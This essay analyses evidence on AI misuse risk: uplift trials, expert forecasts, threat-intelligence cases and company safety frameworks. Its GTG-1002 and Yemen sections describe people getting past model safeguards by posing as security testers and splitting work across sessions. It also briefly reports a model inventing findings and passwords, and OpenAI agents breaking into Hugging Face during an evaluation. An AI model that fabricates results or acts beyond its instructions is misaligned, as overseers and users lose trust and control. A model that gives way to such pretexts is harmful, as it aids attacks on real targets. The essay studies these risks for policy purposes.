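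The study gives fairly convincing evidence that retraining would not uncover some large hidden ability, since OpenAI used its own best training methods and the model still improved little at hacking. Retraining only gpt-oss also made it look worse than its rivals in one respect. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a determined adversary might do better.

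The comparison with o3 supports the release less well than the comparison with other downloadable models. People could use o3 only on OpenAI's servers, under its monitoring, so a downloadable model that matches o3 could still add risk.

Wallace and colleagues point out that even that comparison has a weakness, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them adding much. If each new model were 5% more capable than the last, the fifteenth would be about twice as capable as the starting point, although every developer could truthfully say that its own release had changed little. They therefore recommend looking at absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

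### Two controlled trials

In February 2026, two groups published trials testing whether models help novices with biology. Both used models from around the middle of 2025, but the results were very different.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on biology tasks done at a computer. The participants answered hard questions or wrote code, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many participants didn't know how to use them well.

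The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, who attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers told everyone what to achieve but not how, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

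The tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus (of a kind not known to cause disease). Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Assembling DNA went badly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show the hand movements involved.

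Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, which included measuring liquids and measuring genetic material. They estimated that models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

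### What the laboratory trial leaves open

An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes anything from a modest handicap to a large advantage. In the earlier worked example, 10% of attempts got through the construction stage and 1.35 attacks succeeded each year. If the trial's estimate applied to construction, the model would raise successful attacks to about 1.9 a year, but any number from 1.0 to 3.5 would be consistent with the interval.

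The trial was too small to narrow this down. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. With the much lower rate they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

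The trial can rule out the very large uplift its designers had planned to detect, but not a doubling from a low base. If the models had raised completion to 40%, about 31 people in the group with access to them would have finished, but only four did. Based on a simple calculation from the counts, an increase of more than about 7 percentage points is unlikely.

Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an adversary. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and tested the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Other features made success harder. A determined group could work longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which the rules of the trial forbade. It might also learn to use the models better than the volunteers did, 40% of whom never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

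The trial is weak evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill with them are improving. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The trial also did not cover experts, who can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. METR argues that trials of expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run, partly because success is hard to define for a task no one has done before.

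The control groups in both trials also had no models, which doesn't match the decision a developer has to make. An adversary in 2026 already has the models of 2025, including some that nobody can withdraw, so the baseline is higher than internet access alone. To measure the marginal risk of a new release, a trial would have to give one group the new model and another the best model already available. The difference between these groups could be much smaller than the difference between having a model and having none.

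### From test results to risk

None of these tests measures how likely a disaster is, so researchers have asked experts to guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

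The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of those surveyed did not expect that until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done it by April 2025.

The survey also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. That drop would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. The lower estimate assumes both measures, so it doesn't show what the AI companies' safeguards would achieve alone.

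These numbers are too rough for fine comparisons. The experts assigned a slightly higher risk to a good score on a written test than to millions of novices being able to make a virus, even though the second is far more alarming.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results before they knew them. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Forecasters with good records but no special knowledge of the subject came closest, at 8% and 16%.

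In the two surveys, experts underestimated how quickly models would master the written test and overestimated how well novices would do with the models' help. Someone who corrected only the first error would conclude that the experts had underestimated the danger.

When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That estimate covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, which is one reason a trial of novices might not change it much. They raised the estimate to 0.7% when asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 5% of the other group. They evidently thought a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only about double the risk.

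### When a developer cannot rule out danger

When models did worse than experts on biology exams, a developer could use a low score to help rule out serious uplift. A high score doesn't prove that a model would provide such uplift. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues write that a model that performs badly in their hacking simulations almost certainly lacks important skills, but one that performs well hasn't necessarily reached the High capability threshold. As METR observes, models now beat experts on most biology exams, so the exams can no longer help rule out serious uplift.

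A developer in this position often can't wait for better evidence. METR says companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to prepare, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers have therefore tended to treat a failure to rule out danger as grounds for caution. METR, one of whose staff helped lead the trial, supports part of this approach. It argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop and they improve with use.

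Critics object that this reverses the burden of proof. A restriction certainly burdens researchers and other legitimate users, so it seems fair to ask whoever imposes it to show that the danger is real. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available research and found it to be at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and openness. The best-designed study since then, the laboratory trial, found no significant uplift on its main measure.

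The objection is strongest when no test result could satisfy the developer. No trial can prove that uplift is exactly zero, because even a very large trial's confidence interval includes some possible increase. If the developer treats a high exam score as a reason for caution, and also treats a trial that finds no effect as a reason for caution because it was too small, the tests no longer affect the decision.

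The developer can avoid this by stating before the trial how much uplift would matter. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. If a developer had set that as its limit, the models tested in the 2025 trial would have passed, at least for novices under those conditions. If it had set the limit at a doubling, the result would have been inconclusive, and the developer would have known in advance that it needed more participants.

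How much doubt is enough to justify a precaution also depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage and a $20 million classifier would prevent it. The classifier is worth having if the chance of the attack is above 0.2%. If the only way to prevent the attack were to withhold the model, at a cost of $2 billion in lost benefits, the chance would have to be above 20%. Being unable to rule out an attack may justify the classifier, but it is a poor argument for withholding the model without a rough estimate of how likely the attack is.

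Finally, it matters whether the developer can tighten the safeguards after release. METR accepts that a company might release a model on its own servers, then run a trial and tighten the safeguards if the result is bad, provided that misuse in the meantime is unlikely. A company that publishes the weights can't do this, so it has more reason to insist on strong evidence of safety before release.

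## What observed misuse shows about adversaries

Trials and simulated attacks measure what a model could do for an adversary, but not whether anyone is trying to use it that way. Developers and governments need *threat intelligence* to find that out, which is evidence of what adversaries are doing, gathered from accounts, networks, informants or incidents. It is mainly relevant to the first premise of the argument for a restriction, that some adversary wants to cause the harm.

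### From an alarm to a published case

An investigation of misuse on a hosted model often begins when a classifier blocks a request or flags an odd pattern of use. Staff then read the account's other sessions and look for accounts that share its IP addresses or working habits. Anthropic used automated safeguards and its own investigations to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

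The investigators also try to work out who is behind the accounts, which they call attribution. Most of the evidence is circumstantial. In one espionage case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an operator spoke Russian, used the handle "JackPoterz" and pursued Ukrainian and other European government targets. Anthropic judged this consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. In another case, it could say only that the user was in China and probably tied to a defence manufacturer. Analysts used to treat skilled work as a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic says this no longer works because AI lets lone individuals run operations that once needed a team.

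The developer then bans the accounts, warns victims where it can, shares what it has learned with authorities and other companies, and publishes some of the cases.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

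The operators picked the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People intervened at a few decision points. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

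The group's deception worked long enough for it to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities.

Outside security researchers were sceptical, complaining that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the internet addresses, file names and similar traces that defenders could look for on their own networks. Without these, nobody else could check the account or make much use of it. Some doubted that attackers had got such dependable work from a model that defenders often found unreliable. Anthropic also didn't explain what linked the group to the Chinese state. Its September 2026 report does list indicators for several cases.

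The 80 to 90% figure also calls for some caution, because Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. A person couldn't type several requests a second, but an ordinary automated scanner could send them that fast. The figure also measures Claude's share of the work, which is different from uplift. GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and a state-backed group can hire people who know how to use them. Estimating uplift would require knowing how many of the 30 targets the group would have breached without Claude. Claude sometimes made its operators' job harder by exaggerating its findings and occasionally inventing them, including passwords that didn't work.

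If Anthropic's attribution is right, the case is good evidence of intent, because a well-resourced group chose to attack real targets with a commercial model even though the model's owner could watch what the group was doing.

### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, weapons software, biological research and *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers.

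Anthropic says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigates. The Russian-speaking operator described above had AI agents check whether security products recognised the group's malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt the malware until the product missed it. Defenders have traditionally made attackers' work harder by learning to recognise their tools, but automated rebuilding would remove much of that benefit. Among criminals, Anthropic found suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who in one intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

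Six cases concern conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, partly because the cell hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. The cell test-fired a rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours the users asked Claude what had gone wrong. The cell's intent is hardly in doubt, but Anthropic's ban may have come late, since the cell had already built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

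The adversaries in the distillation cases are companies. Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories used false accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. On misuse, Anthropic worries that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Because Anthropic competes with these laboratories, outside confirmation of its claims would be useful.

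Each company sees only its own systems, but other companies' reports of related activity partly make up for this. In July 2026 Microsoft described the Russian-speaking operator's method of delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, which it called CaptiveCrunch. Google has published a tracker of distillation attacks, and OpenAI has been drawing attention to them since early 2025.

Earlier threat reports from OpenAI and Google help put GTG-1002 in context. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that the adversaries it had caught were adding AI to familiar methods to work faster, and that its models hadn't given them new kinds of attack. A month later Google described users who got past refusals by pretending to be in a hacking competition, much as GTG-1002's operators pretended to be security testers. OpenAI's conclusion was more modest than Anthropic's, but the two are compatible, because an attack made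 of familiar steps can still do more damage if one person can run thirty of them at once.

### Five biological research cases

The biological cases are much harder to interpret. Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, and wrote of the people involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse.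 Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with the research.

In the second case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

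In the third case, a customer of an account reseller used Opus 5, a far stronger model, to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in its progress reports. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through because it is designed to stop novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophic harm.

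These cases show clearly that scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve want its models and will go to some trouble to get them. They are much weaker evidence that anyone wanted a weapon. A scientist in such a country has to evade the regional block to use Claude at all, whether for a vaccine or a weapon, so the evasion does little to distinguish the two. The military institute and the deliberately vague reports are more suspicious, although armies also study natural diseases and laboratories keep unpublished work from their rivals.

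Anthropic argues that sophisticated adversaries disguise their work as plausible civilian research, and that some scientists may not know what their own programme is for. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The warning is fair, but it makes innocence hard to establish. If investigators treat both open malice and apparent innocence as evidence of a weapons programme, no observation can count against the suspicion. They need to look for signs that are more common in weapons programmes than in ordinary laboratories.

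Anthropic takes the cases as evidence of dual-use research (research with both peaceful and harmful uses) by state-linked institutions that evade its controls, not as a sign of an imminent biological threat. Some of the press coverage went further. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to "potential plots" but explained that Anthropic couldn't tell whether the purpose was legitimate. A policymaker who read only the Examiner article would rate adversaries' intent much too high.

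The misuse cases support trusted access. The same request can come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons scientist, so a classifier that reads only the text will either block the researcher or let the weapons scientist through. A developer that also knows who the user is has a better chance of telling them apart.

### How governments state their judgements

Intelligence agencies can use intercepted messages, informants and reports from many victims, so they see beyond one company's servers. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. According to *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), they called for a response from whole organisations and the whole of society. This was a call for potential targets to improve their defences.

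British analysts use a published scale on which a *realistic possibility* means roughly 40 to 50%, *likely or probable* 55 to 75%, *highly likely* 80 to 90%, and *almost certain* 95% or more. The American scale is similar, with *likely* covering 55 to 80%.

A confidence rating expresses how good the evidence behind a judgement is, not how likely the event is. An analyst can give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads with high confidence. The same analyst might give an unfamiliar group a 50% chance of attempting an attack with low confidence, because one new informant could change the estimate completely. American rules forbid analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

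The academic paper *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the same vocabulary in considering how wars that don't involve fighting between great powers might worsen catastrophic terrorism, partly through AI. It finds, with low confidence, a realistic possibility that AI-enabled coordination would increase how often terrorists attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. With confidence this low, the chance might be far above or below 50%, so a developer shouldn't conclude that the danger is small, and better evidence would be especially valuable.

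Even a precise probability can leave out how much AI would help attackers, which a release decision needs to take into account. In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective by 2027. "Almost certainly" describes the chance of some improvement, not its size. The centre also said that organisations would need to keep pace with AI to stay secure, which is advice about defence rather than about whether to release a system.

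The United States government has moved somewhat closer to involvement in release decisions. *Guardrails Under Test* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified way to measure the models' cyber abilities.

Outsiders can't check the sources behind secret evidence. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* describes how the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 based on defectors' false claims and policymakers' faulty assumptions about weapons of mass destruction. Agreement among analysts adds little support for a claim if they all rely on the same informant.

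### Who gets caught, and who gets published

Threat reports describe the adversaries who were caught, and these may differ a good deal from the rest. Suppose 1,000 accounts misuse a model, with skilled adversaries running 200 of them and careless users running the other 800. If the developer catches and bans 5% of the skilled adversaries' accounts and 50% of the careless users' accounts, it bans 10 skilled adversaries and 400 careless users. Skilled adversaries then make up 2.4% of the bans but 20% of the accounts misusing the model. A developer that treated its bans as a representative sample would underestimate the share of skilled adversaries by a factor of about eight.

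The method of detection also affects which activities look common. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Malware is relatively easy for a classifier to recognise. A request for help with a polite business email may be part of preparing a fraud, but it looks like an ordinary request.

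Adversaries also use models from more than one company. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a hacking group that used models from Anthropic, SpaceX and Moonshot AI against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. Each developer could have seen only part of that campaign. Developers can't see how adversaries use their open-weight models on private hardware.

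Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search gives a better idea of how common worrying research is than five cases selected because they were worrying.

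Interviews can reveal misuse that developers missed or never published. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, describes a researcher's interviews in 2025 and early 2026 with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to improve its weapons and tactics, study failed attacks and protect its secrets. They may misremember or exaggerate, and they can't say how the group would have fared without AI. But their accounts suggest that a lack of published cases is poor evidence that terrorists aren't using these systems.

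*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more sceptical, arguing that many predicted threats are still hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The interviews are more consistent with this than they seem. A chatbot is cheap and easy to use, and Boko Haram apparently used one to get better at the kind of violence it already practised. Neither source shows a group using AI to obtain a weapon of mass destruction.

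### What a quiet year proves

If a capability has been available for a year and nobody has seen a major attack, that is some evidence that the danger was exaggerated. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose that an analyst gives even odds to two hypotheses. On the first, the capability causes one visible attack a year on average. On the second, it causes one every ten years. If attacks arrive at random, the chance of a year without any is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%, on the first hypothesis, and *e*⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%, on the second. After one quiet year, the probability of the first hypothesis is

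0.368 / (0.368 + 0.905) ≈ 29%.

So the analyst should worry less, but the question is far from settled. A second year without an attack lowers the figure to 14%, and a little over three such years would bring it below 5%. A single attack in the first year would have raised it to 80%.

The result also depends on how often investigators recognise AI's part in an attack. If they recognise it in only half of the attacks, the expected rates of visible attacks are 0.5 and 0.05 a year, and a year with no visible attacks lowers the probability of the first hypothesis only to 39%.

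A restriction weakens the inference much further. Suppose the two hypotheses describe what open access would cause, but the developer restricted the model all year and the restriction prevented 95% of attacks. The expected rates under restriction are 0.05 and 0.005, so a quiet year is very likely on either hypothesis, and observing one lowers the probability of the first only from 50% to 49%. Neither the developer nor its critics can cite the quiet year as proof of whether the restriction was necessary.

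Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos-class models. But Fable has strict safeguards and the general public has no access to Mythos, so the record is some evidence of how the models fared under those conditions and very little evidence of what would have happened without them. The record of a comparable model with weaker protection would be more informative, as it was with the smaller public version of GPT-2.

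The calculation assumes that the danger stays the same, which is doubtful when models improve every few months. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". For example, in the two decades after the invasion of Iraq, terrorists produced only crude weapons of mass destruction, despite many warnings. *History of Hype* accepts that record but argues that AI and synthetic biology could break the pattern. The record is good evidence about the baseline in those years, including how rarely anyone attempts an attack that is technically possible, but much weaker evidence about a group helped by a capable AI system.

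### Predictions that could fail

Analysts can make threat assessments easier to check by stating their predictions in advance. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it.

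Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, said in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he expects the first major event to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded model that its developer hosts. He defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

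A forecast like this is easy to score only if somebody defines its terms beforehand. One problem is deciding how much help from a model makes an attack "AI-enabled". A single question to a chatbot shouldn't be enough, but a strict test would require investigators to judge whether the attack would have failed without the model's help. Another is deciding what counts as "poorly safeguarded". After an attack, people will be inclined to describe the model that way *because* the attacker got help from it, and then the forecast would almost always be scored as correct. An independent body could avoid this by rating the main models every few months, for example by how long experts need to jailbreak them, and using the last rating before the attack.

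The forecasters should also attach a probability to each prediction, so that a judge can calculate its Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the prediction comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, so confidence improves a forecaster's score only when it is justified.

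Nine good scores would be weaker evidence than they seem, because all nine predictions concern the same event. If the attacker used an open-weight model, several related predictions might come true together. Predictions about how an attack will happen also can't be scored until one occurs, so they can't show whether its likelihood has been overestimated.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". A year without incidents wouldn't refute this, since a risk can be credible without anything happening. His forecast about open-weight models is much easier to test. He observed that they have stayed about six months behind the best hosted models, so one of them might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. An evaluator could check this in January 2027 by running the best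 downloadable model and those two through the same simulated networks.

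## Company rules that turn an assessment into a release decision

Even with good evidence about a model and its likely misusers, a developer still has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Several developers have tried to decide this in advance in published policies. Anthropic calls the principle behind its policy an *if-then* commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, such as being able to help make dangerous weapons, then the company should introduce stricter safeguards. That level is called a *capability threshold*.

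METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. Their procedures are broadly similar. The developer writes a misuse scenario, works out which abilities the adversary would need from a model, and sets a threshold at those abilities. If a new model crosses the threshold in testing, the developer has to add the matching safeguards before release. A senior person or committee then reviews the evidence and approves or refuses the release. METR also found commitments to stop development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards for it are ready.

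Setting the threshold before the model is finished matters because a company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to judge the danger acceptable. A threshold written a year earlier is harder to dispute, provided the company doesn't rewrite it.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and has revised it often. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern AI systems that sabotage their overseers or automate research, and two concern people who want chemical or biological weapons. In its system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, Anthropic calls the weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

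CB-1 covers known ("non-novel") weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

CB-2 covers *novel* weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The adversary is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" the team needs. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

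When a model crosses CB-1, Anthropic commits to protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers for dangerous requests with exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, threat intelligence, and security against theft of the model's weights. These protections don't require Anthropic to withhold the model. In fact, the exemptions only make sense if other people are using the model with the classifiers on.

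For CB-2, Anthropic promises protections at least that strong over a wider range of uses, and will advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to such threats. The policy separately recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. Under that standard, even well-funded and well-staffed adversaries should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, or to cause a catastrophe by stealing or modifying it. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security of about SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by RAND. It says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so for CB-2, the more dangerous of the two thresholds, it has promised less than it believes safety would require.

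The wording of CB-2 has also changed. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, the earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In May 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a test of whether a model can substitute for a specialist, and described the change as a clarification. The change may be substantive, because a model that could save an expert team months of work without replacing the best specialist in the field might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anyone comparing Anthropic's findings from before and after May 2026 needs to know which wording applied.

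Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the company's responsible scaling policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead.

### OpenAI's novices and experts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

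In biology and chemistry, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help they would not otherwise have had, to novices (anyone with basic relevant training) trying to create known threats. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn very similar lines, with a lower threshold for helping beginners make known weapons and a higher one for helping specialists develop new ones.

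OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

The cyber thresholds do not specify an adversary. A model is rated High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Both thresholds assume that someone intends to attack, which is reasonable for hacking after cases such as GTG-1002.

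A Critical rating can still lead to a limited release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company gave Astra that rating, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports another case from 5 November 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which was built to find and exploit security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers who do authorised security work. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High.

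A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees both.

OpenAI has been changing this system since July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Preparedness Framework would evolve. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify the new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. These changes mostly concern models that act outside their instructions. OpenAI was still using its existing Critical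 threshold when it rated Astra in September.

### Google DeepMind's critical levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) explains how the company sets its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the level as the minimum set of capabilities the model would need. This method converts a misuse scenario into a rule quite directly, but it sets no threshold for paths that nobody foresaw.

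In that version, a model reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gave people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add severe expected harm. This covers more adversaries than OpenAI's novice standard, because a group with modest funds can have considerable skill. Taken literally, "expected harm" also requires an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes in its weapons thresholds.

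The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published on 17 April. It keeps the critical levels and, according to an update to an earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025), adds Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. When a model reaches a critical level, the company has to apply mitigations and an appropriate standard of security. According to ConductAtlas, a designated internal body must also accept a *safety case* before broad deployment. A safety case, also used in the aviation and nuclear industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

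*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, lists harmful manipulation among the kinds of misuse the framework covers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead use its terms of service to ban political campaigning and lobbying, and watch for violations after release. Google therefore considers the threat from propagandists when deciding whether to release a model, while OpenAI deals with it mainly through account enforcement.

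### A "High" rating without proof

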